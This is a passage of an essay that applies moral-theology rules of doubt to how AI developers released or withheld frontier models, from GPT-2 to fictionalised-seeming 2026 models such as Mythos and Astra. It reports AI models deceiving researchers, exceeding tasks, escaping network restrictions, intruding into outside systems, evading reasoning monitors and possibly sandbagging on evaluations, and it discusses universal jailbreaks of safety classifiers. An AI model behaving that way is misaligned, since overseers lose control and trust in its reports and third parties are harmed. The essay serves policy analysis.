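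The argument is stronger if the rival is more careless and the company's release would keep the rival's version off the market. Suppose the rival's version has a 6 per cent chance of being dangerous. Its value is then 10 − 1,010 × 0.06 = −50.6. If the company can only release or hold, it should release when the rival is more than about 19 per cent likely to act. If it can also test, and the only danger we count is that the rival gets ahead during the test, it should still test first unless the chance of that is above about 30 per cent.

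These figures apply only if the company's release would stop the rival's. This is often doubtful, because companies that come second usually release their products too. If the rival would release anyway, the company's release prevents nothing and may add a second danger. A company that wants to release also has a motive to exaggerate its rival's carelessness. All five developers could end up releasing, each believing itself the careful one and trying to forestall the others.

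This argument would be much weaker if a government could restrain all the developers at once. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that the possibility of transformative AI justifies radical efforts to keep such options open. But Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a powerful system of control, and that a temporary pause could become permanent. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting because the landowner can still develop the land later, so it gives much less support to a pause that nobody could end.

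## AI safeguards imposed under doubt, 2019 to early 2026

AI developers have had to choose between releasing a model and holding it back since at least February 2019. That month OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam in bulk. Over the next nine months it released larger versions and watched for abuse between releases. It published the full model in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then other researchers had published a copy of about the same size. Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger.

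Publishing GPT-2 was irreversible because anyone could keep a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic now usually keep their strongest models on computers they control and offer access over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and change the safeguards later. They can therefore release a model with stronger safeguards, an option missing from the release-or-hold table.

### Thresholds and the burden of proof

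Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It set in advance the *capability thresholds*, or levels of dangerous ability, that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines one threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

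Anthropic had to apply the stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. It therefore had to apply them when tests were inconclusive. This reversed the usual burden of proof, in which someone who wants a company to take a costly precaution has to produce evidence of danger. A developer makes a *precautionary classification* when it treats a model as past a threshold because it cannot rule this out.

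Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI refers to moral theology, but this rule is close to moderate tutiorism, because the developer may rely on ordinary safeguards only if the case that the model is dangerous is slight. Even probabilists could accept the rule, since they required the safer course when an action might physically harm other people, as with the pharmacist's bottles.

The rule is strict about safeguards, but it does not require the developer to hold the model back. The table adds a third option, release with stronger safeguards, to the earlier choice between releasing the model and holding it back. In these invented figures, the stronger safeguards reduce the benefit by a tenth and the damage by nine-tenths.

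| | Harmless | Dangerous | Expected value at a 0.1% chance of danger | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with ordinary safeguards | +10 | −1,000 | 8.99 | −40.5 |
| Release with strong safeguards | +9 | −100 | 8.89 | 3.55 |
| Hold | 0 | −50 | −0.05 | −2.5 |

Strong safeguards are better than ordinary ones when the chance of danger is above 1/901, or about 0.11 per cent, and better than holding the model back when it is below about 15 per cent. Under Levi's two-step rule, a company whose experts put the chance of danger between 0.1 and 5 per cent should therefore release the model with strong safeguards, though under maximin it should still hold the model back.

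This result depends on how well the safeguards work, so a developer that can't rule out danger also has to know how good they are. If they prevent only half the damage, releasing with them is worth −16.45 at a 5 per cent chance of danger, and the company should hold.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its "AI Safety Levels", although it had not determined that the model needed them. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the same in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* and described the worry as a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh, getting help with a far more destructive weapon.

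In the most direct test, Anthropic gave groups of people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk, so the result was within the acceptable range. But each group had only eight to ten members, and if the true average without AI were 22 per cent, the ratio would have been above 2.8. Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out the danger.

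Opus 4's other tests gave mixed results. It scored 83 and 72 per cent on two long virology tasks, where a score below 50 per cent would have ruled out danger and one above 80 per cent would have indicated it. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that Anthropic considered worrying, and everyone in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake.

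A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a ratio of 1.70 and scored between 50 and 80 per cent on both virology tasks. Anthropic decided that the model did not need the ASL-3 safeguards. The decision was probably reasonable, since experts who questioned both models found Sonnet 4 much less worrying, but it shows that "cannot rule out" is a judgement rather than a measurement. Ho and Berg, researchers at the institute Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4, and whether developers' tests measure the risk that an amateur will make a weapon.

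The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to resist "universal jailbreaks", ways of wording requests that reliably defeat a model's defences. It also paid outsiders to find such jailbreaks, and used more than 100 security controls to stop people stealing the model. The classifiers needed moderate extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, though vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

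OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI rated it "High" for biological and chemical risk, a level it defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it. This is a good argument for precaution, because a developer that compares each model only with the last could pass the threshold without noticing a large change.

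The evidence was again mixed. Specialists gave the agent ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for an earlier model. Seven experts who tried it thought it could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set such people back by months.

OpenAI then tested novices on two quizzes about biological agents. Their average score was 44.7 per cent without the AI agent and 50.5 per cent with it on one quiz, and 37.8 per cent without it and 36.9 per cent with it on the other. These results make a large benefit unlikely, but OpenAI was testing the product to check its safeguards, so low scores could mean that the safeguards were working rather than that the underlying model was harmless.

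OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, had two other AI systems monitor every conversation, and banned users who sought help with weapons. These safeguards also restricted biologists whose work on viruses and other organisms could lead to vaccines as well as weapons. The agent would not give detailed help with some of this work, although OpenAI was planning a programme for trusted researchers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 35 per cent of the stricter monitor's flags were false alarms.

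*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the agent's safety report, was more critical because OpenAI had not said whether it met its own standard for securing a "High" model against theft. The reviewer also thought the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly check such a claim. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same "High" biological rating.

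### GPT-5.3-Codex and doubtful safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI applied the rule to cyberattacks. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rated a new programming model "High" because the company could not rule out that the model could automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of serious software flaws.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests. In one, it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI calls passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be dangerous at this level, so the results left open whether GPT-5.3-Codex was. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved 86 per cent of its network-attack challenges but none of the problems in a harder test of planning and carrying out multi-stage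 attacks.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which makes a precautionary classification sound like a finding. When the same label is used for both, people can easily forget that nobody has shown the danger to be real. If a later model does turn out to be dangerous, they could also forget that its "High" rating means more than this one.

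The new safeguards caused problems for people who defend computer systems, because defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model. Users who often made such requests had to verify their identity to keep full access. On examples harder than ordinary traffic, OpenAI's monitor was right about only 37 per cent of the user requests and 24 per cent of the model answers it flagged. The figures therefore do not mean that it wrongly flags most of what people do.

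The monitor also missed about 22 per cent of the prohibited or high-risk requests in the same test. If each attempt had an independent 22 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and several flagged requests might get the attacker banned first. But outside testers found six complete universal jailbreaks of the monitor in 1,375 hours, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found one in about ten hours.

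OpenAI released the model anyway. It said that the monitor was only one of several layers, that it would fix the weaknesses, and that it could detect and ban people who got past the monitor. These points are relevant, but OpenAI had shifted the burden of proof. It added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, yet it released the model without ruling out that the safeguards would fail. A consistent tutiorist would treat both doubts the same way.

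OpenAI can rightly reply that no safeguard is certain to work, so requiring certainty would forbid every release, as absolute tutiorism would. But a developer could still set a numerical standard for safeguards in advance, such as how many hours they must withstand attacks by skilled testers. Without one, the company decides whether the results are good enough after seeing them, when it wants to launch.

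### What a null result shows

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices in an actual laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work, without instruction, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and the rest to use AI models as well, including Claude Opus 4 without safety classifiers.

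Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to show that AI made novices worse, but there was also no sign that it helped them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted in a survey that 27 per cent would succeed with AI and 12 per cent without.

The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people with AI than without it reached the step. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their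 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might reduce the chance of success by about a quarter, more than double it, or have an effect somewhere in between.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result therefore does not show that Anthropic and OpenAI had been too cautious about biology.

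We can estimate how far the main result should change someone's mind. Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with AI. That split is about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as it is if AI doubles a novice's chance of success. Suppose someone had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that AI doubled it and an 80 per cent chance that it made no difference. On this result alone, the chance of a doubling falls to

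0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 2.4) = 9 per cent.

So the null result is real evidence against the danger but does not rule it out. Whether 9 per cent is low enough to drop the safeguards depends on how bad the harm would be and on the burden the safeguards impose, which is fairly small in these cases.

Anthropic's decision to activate its safeguards in May 2025 should be judged by the evidence it had then, which was a planning trial with a result close to the limit and some worried experts. The later trial began in June, so even a conclusive null result would not have shown that the decision was wrong. Similarly, Jill was right to give her patient drug A even if drug B later turned out to be the cure, because she could not have known that.

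New evidence should affect whether the safeguards stay, though. If a developer would keep them no matter how many large trials found no effect, "cannot rule out" would have become a standard that no evidence could meet. But models change faster than trials can test them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, since newer models and more practised users may do better. Their trial is therefore much less reassuring about Opus 4's successors than about Opus 4 itself.

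### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

In each of these cases the developer had its safeguards ready and could release the model. A stricter part of Anthropic's policy applied when safeguards were not ready. According to the original 2023 version, quoted in PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety procedures fell behind its models. A precautionary rule becomes burdensome in that situation, because the safer course is to hold off.

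Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says the company's main justification was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. This is a version of the argument from careless rivals. Anthropic had also expected governments to help with safeguards that no single company could provide, such as defences against hackers working for a state. AINews reports that the company had reconsidered how well such assumptions had held up.

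Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

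Critics objected that people had understood the old policy as a promise to pause even if other companies did not. Defenders of the change answered that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The warning fairly answers the charge of deception, but only weakly answers the complaint that the pledge was worth little. A promise to pause matters most when rivals keep going, and Anthropic withdrew it while they were doing so.

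Outside reviewers could still help by exposing a weak argument for a release, which a company judging its own safeguards might miss. But an accurate report of a risk does not oblige anyone to reduce it.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. Version 3.1, from April 2026, made clearer that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Unlike the original pledge, this does not oblige Anthropic to pause. The appendix on competitors remained in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

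If every developer made pausing conditional on having a significant lead, at most one would ever have to pause, because at most one can be significantly ahead of all the others. In a close race, every developer could follow its policy without pausing, even if all of them had models past a threshold and none had adequate safeguards.

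## Releasing or withholding frontier models, April to December 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but decided not to make it generally available. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) calls the decision unusual. When developers had doubts about Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, they released the models with added safeguards. The doubt about Mythos Preview was whether the public should have it at all, and OpenAI faced the same question twice by the end of September.

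### Mythos for vetted users and Fable for everyone else

Anthropic was worried about hacking because Mythos Preview was, it said, "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It therefore gave the model to Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members could use it to repair their software. The members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it was not selling.

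Anthropic later found a way to sell models this strong. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that it developed a second line, Claude Fable, with safeguards that block or limit the model's work in risky areas. By late November the newest versions were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but security teams and biologists must pass vetting before they can use Mythos.

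On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent, so the safeguards hinder ordinary science very little. The loss to people who defend computer systems is harder to judge, because Anthropic reports only Mythos's scores on its main cybersecurity tests.

### Astra

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Critical is the level above "High", the rating OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex. A model reaches Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

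OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It was already dealing with a July incident in which AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Astra had no part in that, but in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both events as reasons for caution. It stopped some of its training for two weeks and did not restart its largest run until 28 August.

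By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In an assessment led by experts, Astra also built an attack on a hardened browser that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. It distinguished this finding from its precautionary classification in August more clearly than it had separated precaution from finding with GPT-5.3-Codex.

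Once OpenAI had decided that Astra was dangerous, the remaining doubt was about the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers were meant to catch some of the rest.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would do harm without being asked. It gave models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack, with an opportunity to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

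This is a large improvement, but a score of zero does not prove that the model never misbehaves. A model with a 3 per cent chance of misbehaving in each test would still pass all of 100 independent tests about 5 per cent of the time. Even a far lower rate would matter once customers were giving the model millions of tasks.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch most people could use it for defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but not for building attacks. OpenAI planned to let trusted users do more later.

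eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out a tension in the evidence. Astra behaved better than earlier models, but it was harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. OpenAI was relying on that monitoring as a second layer of defence. Suppose that a model tries something unauthorised in one task in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 per cent of these attempts. Only one task in 100,000 then goes wrong. But if the model is good at hiding its reasoning when it misbehaves, the monitor might miss half of them, and one task in 2,000 goes wrong. Two layers are much less reassuring if the second is weakest when the first has failed.

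### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the October launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

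OpenAI had therefore released a model that it considered a Critical hacking risk and withheld its successor because of how that successor behaved. The two decisions are consistent, because people can reasonably use a model with dangerous abilities if it uses them only when asked.

In another incident during training, on 20 September, a model used a configuration error to get around OpenAI's network restrictions and reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

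The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. The delay lasted less than two months, and OpenAI used it to change its safeguards, so it was closer to testing before release than to withholding the technology permanently.

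According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend). But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Poor reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released, so GPT-6.2 may still report its work better than GPT-6.1 did. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell how much improvement OpenAI required.

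### What each rule would have required

The theologians wrote about sin, so the verdicts below extend their rules to a kind of case they never considered. In September, OpenAI had to decide whether to release Astra with attack-building blocked. The less safe opinion is that OpenAI may release it, and the safer opinion is that it must not. For now, suppose that the risk to other people does not change which rules are available.

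| Rule | What would permit the release | Was the September evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute tutiorism | Certainty that the safeguards will hold | No, and no test could supply it |
| Moderate tutiorism | Such strong evidence that the case for failure is slight | Probably not |
| Probabiliorism | A clearly better case that they will hold than that they will fail | Yes, if OpenAI's judgement was sound |
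| Equiprobabilism | A notably better case that they will hold, because the duty to have them is certain | Perhaps |
| Probabilism | A solid case that they will hold, even if the case for failure is better | Yes |
| Laxism | Any slight case that they will hold | Yes |
| Compensationism | A benefit in proportion to the chance and gravity of failure | It depends on figures that nobody has |

"Hold" means preventing severe harm, since no safeguard stops every bad request. The moderate tutiorist verdict depends partly on timing. On 1 September, two days before the launch, OpenAI announced that it believed the safeguards were good enough, while its own testers were still running a new round of attacks on them. A moderate tutiorist would have waited for the results.

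An equiprobabilist would have treated August and September differently. On 7 August it was doubtful whether Astra was dangerous enough to make the strongest safeguards a duty, so OpenAI would have been free to do without them if the evidence was evenly balanced. After 1 September the duty was certain and the doubt was whether OpenAI had fulfilled it, so evenly balanced evidence would no longer have been enough to treat the duty as met. OpenAI was stricter in August than equiprobabilism requires, because it tightened its controls as soon as it could not rule out the danger.

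Compensationism is the most useful rule for judging the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose a serious failure has a gravity of 1,000 and releasing the first Astra brought a benefit of 10. OpenAI could then accept up to a 1 per cent chance of failure. But customers already had GPT-6 Astra when GPT-6.1 was ready, so only the improvement counts as a benefit. If that is worth 2, the added chance of failure must be no more than 0.2 per cent. An upgrade therefore needs better evidence of safety than the original product, unless the upgrade is safer. Developers may assume the opposite because the earlier model has been on sale without a disaster.

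### When the danger falls on other people

Most of the table is irrelevant if the theologians' exceptions apply. Even probabilists required the safer course when an action might physically injure someone else. For example, a hunter who sees something moving in a thicket may not shoot if it might be a person. If someone used Astra to attack a hospital's computers, the attack could injure patients who had neither bought the model nor agreed to the risk.

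AI agents that exceeded their instructions have already affected outsiders. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* describes an OpenAI agent that, while researching health spending in June, got into an Australian government website and then three more government systems. The website held only aggregate statistics, separate from individual patients' claims. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without the researchers' permission in 10 of 122 runs. One created fake identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute thought some of the tasks had been difficult or impossible to complete as intended, which helps to explain the behaviour.

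A developer can share responsibility for harm that a criminal does with its model, as a pharmacist does when he hands poison to a customer he has reason to suspect. The objection that the company only sells a tool has some force for ordinary tools, but it has none when the model itself takes an unauthorised action, because then there is no criminal to blame. OpenAI accepts responsibility for both kinds of harm in *Path to Astra*, which says the company's safeguards must protect against malicious users and the model's own misaligned actions.

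If the exception applies, a probabilist and a probabiliorist have to judge Astra by the same strict standard. Requiring absolute certainty of safety would forbid every release, so Connell's test is more workable, because it requires only that no reasonable probability of the opposite remains.

For a model like Astra, this would mean that a competent person who had seen all the evidence would no longer seriously expect the safeguards to allow severe harm. The developer would have to show that skilled attackers had failed for a set number of hours to find a reliable way around the safeguards, that the monitor caught misbehaviour even when the model tried to conceal it, and that a period of limited use had produced no serious incident. A developer could specify these conditions in advance and meet them, so the standard does not amount to a ban. OpenAI had some evidence of each kind in September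 but had not published a threshold that would have stopped the release.

### The harm done by withholding

Withholding a model can also hurt people who had no say in the decision. The flaws that Mythos Preview found were in the software before Anthropic built the model, and a criminal might discover them without it. If defenders do not get the model, a hospital may remain open to an attack that the defenders could have prevented. So withholding is not obviously the safer course. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery for a dying patient raises the same doubt.

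Connell's exception for the dying customer does not fit this case well, because that customer both gains from the medicine and bears the risk. Mythos may lead to better software at one hospital and an attack on another. The exception also applies only when there is no safer way to help, but Anthropic could help more safely by giving Mythos to defenders without giving it to everybody.

Suppose, using invented figures, that widely used software has 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders who have the model can repair 200 of them by the end of each month. Attackers exploit 6 per cent of the unrepaired flaws each month if they have such a model and 0.5 per cent if they don't. A rival's equally strong model will reach everyone in the fifth month, whatever the company does.

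| Policy | Flaws exploited in each of five months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 60, 48, 36, 24, 12 | 180 |
| Release to defenders only for four months | 5, 4, 3, 2, 12 | 26 |
| Release to nobody | 5, 5, 5, 5, 60 | 80 |

Withholding the model from everyone is much better than releasing it to everyone, but it wastes the four months. The argument that withholding harms third parties therefore supports giving defenders early access, but not a general release.

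One of the defenders given early access could leak the model or have it stolen. If that happened on the first day, the result would be the same as a general release. On these figures, early access is better than total secrecy only if the chance of a first-day leak or theft is below about 35 per cent. Large companies with good security probably meet that condition, but the chance rises as more organisations join. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

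The organisations left out may be the ones that most need help. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program is less likely than a bank to pass vetting, and attackers can read the program's code. OpenAI also concedes in *Path to Astra* that its safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work. These losses to third parties give the developer a reason to give more defenders access as quickly as it can vet them, or to repair the volunteer's software itself.

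### Who counts as an independent authority

An opinion was solidly probable if five or six learned theologians had reached it independently. A developer that declares its own model safe has not met this test, however many scientists it employs. Those scientists share the same evidence and an employer that profits if they say yes, so they count as one authority at most. Relying on developers alone may also delay reports of incidents. In the Australian case, officials complained that OpenAI had taken almost three months to report the incident.

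OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. More outside evaluators examined GPT-6.2 Astra, and their findings differed. In biology, OpenAI's own tests suggested very little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. In cybersecurity, the UK institute ranked the model among the strongest available, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

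The rules treat this kind of disagreement differently. A probabilist can count both sides as probable and follow the more convenient one. When other people's safety is at stake, one well-supported finding of danger should be enough to delay a release until someone has explained the finding. Sequitur's result should therefore count for more than a single vote against several.

The evaluators may also share a source of error that none of them can see. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Thezvi suspects that the model, intentionally or not, did worse on the biological tests because it sensed an evaluation. If so, evaluators working separately could all make the same mistake.

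Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and each evaluator always passes a safe model but wrongly passes an unsafe one a fifth of the time. If five evaluators pass it and their errors are independent, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 1 in 28,000. Now suppose that 15 per cent of unsafe models would recognise any test and behave well in it. After the same five passes, the chance is still about 1 in 60, and a hundred more evaluators would hardly reduce it. The developer then needs a different kind of evidence, such as records of what the model does in ordinary use or a look at its internal workings.

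Governments have a different sort of authority, because they can forbid a release that experts think is safe, and the developer has to obey. Similarly, for the theologians, an official decision could rule out an opinion that several good authors had defended. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations after the US government lifted export controls and gave its approval. Government permission shows that a release is legal, but it is evidence of safety only if the officials have tested the model or read the results of someone who did.

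### Whose claim comes first

A developer can argue that it is free to sell its products unless someone shows that a sale is wrong. In the equiprobabilists' terms, its liberty is in possession, and a doubtful danger does not override it. The public can apply the same maxim to its own security, which is in possession because people had their health, savings and working hospitals before Astra existed. On this argument, a developer that wants to put that security at risk has to justify doing so.

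The public has the stronger argument. The hunter was free to shoot deer before he came to the thicket, but that freedom never included shooting at something that might be a man. A developer's freedom to sell software likewise never included exposing strangers to serious danger, so when it is doubtful whether a release would do so, the developer cannot claim a prior freedom to proceed.

As with Liguori's vows, the maxim is less convincing than the reasons behind it. The developer chooses whether to create the risk, earns the money and has most of the evidence about the model. If doubt favoured the developer, the developer would have a reason to test less, because each skipped test would leave the danger more doubtful. Putting the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to find out whether the model is dangerous.

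Customers can also have a claim once they depend on a model. A security team that had built its work around Mythos 5 lost something when access stopped, but when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company lost anything they already had. Withholding a new model is therefore easier to justify than withdrawing a released one on the same evidence, and a developer should be slow to release a model it might have to withdraw.

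### Restricted release and the doubtful debt

The theologians allowed one compromise between the safer and the less safe course, in which a man who is 40 per cent likely to owe 100 ducats pays 40. Restricted release looks similar, since the developer is unsure whether it may release the model and so releases part of it.

The resemblance is limited. Forty ducats are worth two-fifths of a hundred, but danger does not usually divide so neatly. Suppose that a million people want to use a model and that ten of them would use it for a serious attack. If the developer lets in a random 40 per cent of them, the chance that at least one attacker gets in is

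1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 99.4 per cent.

The developer has turned away most of its customers, which probably leaves fewer attackers but removes almost none of the risk that an attack will occur. Restriction works only if it separates dangerous users or uses from harmless ones. Vetting separates users, and blocking requests to build attacks while allowing code review separates uses.

The 40 ducats also go to the possible creditor, who is the person with the claim. With a restricted release, the customers get the benefits and strangers bear whatever risk is left. To make the cases more alike, the developer would have to compensate those strangers in some form. Giving defenders early access does something like this when they maintain software that everyone uses. Anthropic paid for Glasswing members to use Mythos Preview, which is closer to paying part of the debt than selling a weakened model would be.

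One feature of the old rule does carry over, because the restrictions on a model can rise with the doubt, as the payment does. OpenAI found that early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra had become easier to trick. It released the model with adjusted refusals and planned to offer the most permissive cybersecurity settings only to a smaller, separately approved group.

### Slowing down and proving safety before training

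In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether anyone needed to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". By November, according to Bloomberg, both companies had said that pacing development would make sense.

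Their competition continued. On 29 September, just after the news that GPT-6.1 Astra would not appear, OpenAI used its *Research* page to announce GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model with "near-Astra intelligence". GPT-6.2 Astra arrived days before Anthropic's scheduled initial public offering. These releases show how little time a company has for extra tests when it sets its pace alone, though they do not show that OpenAI was careless with either model. An agreement among developers would give each of them more time.

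OpenAI also changed what its researchers must do before a model is ready to release. A rule about releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or the escape of 20 September, because both happened inside the company. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved *safety case*, an argument from evidence that the work is safe enough to go ahead. IT之家 reports that OpenAI believes the process delays releases but gives it more confidence in them.

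A central system called Control Room enforces the rule. Each time a job needs output from a model, Control Room checks whether the job still has permission to run, and it can stop a job within 35 seconds of an order. If Control Room breaks down, every job stops. A tutiorist would approve of this design because it treats a job as unsafe when Control Room cannot determine whether the job is safe.

The approval is the weak point, because a safety case written and approved by people who want the experiment to run could become a formality, much as a lax confessor could always find an author to support his penitent. Outside evaluators could check the safety cases for the largest training runs before those runs begin. That would be harder to arrange than testing a finished model, because OpenAI would have to show the evaluators research that it keeps secret from its rivals.
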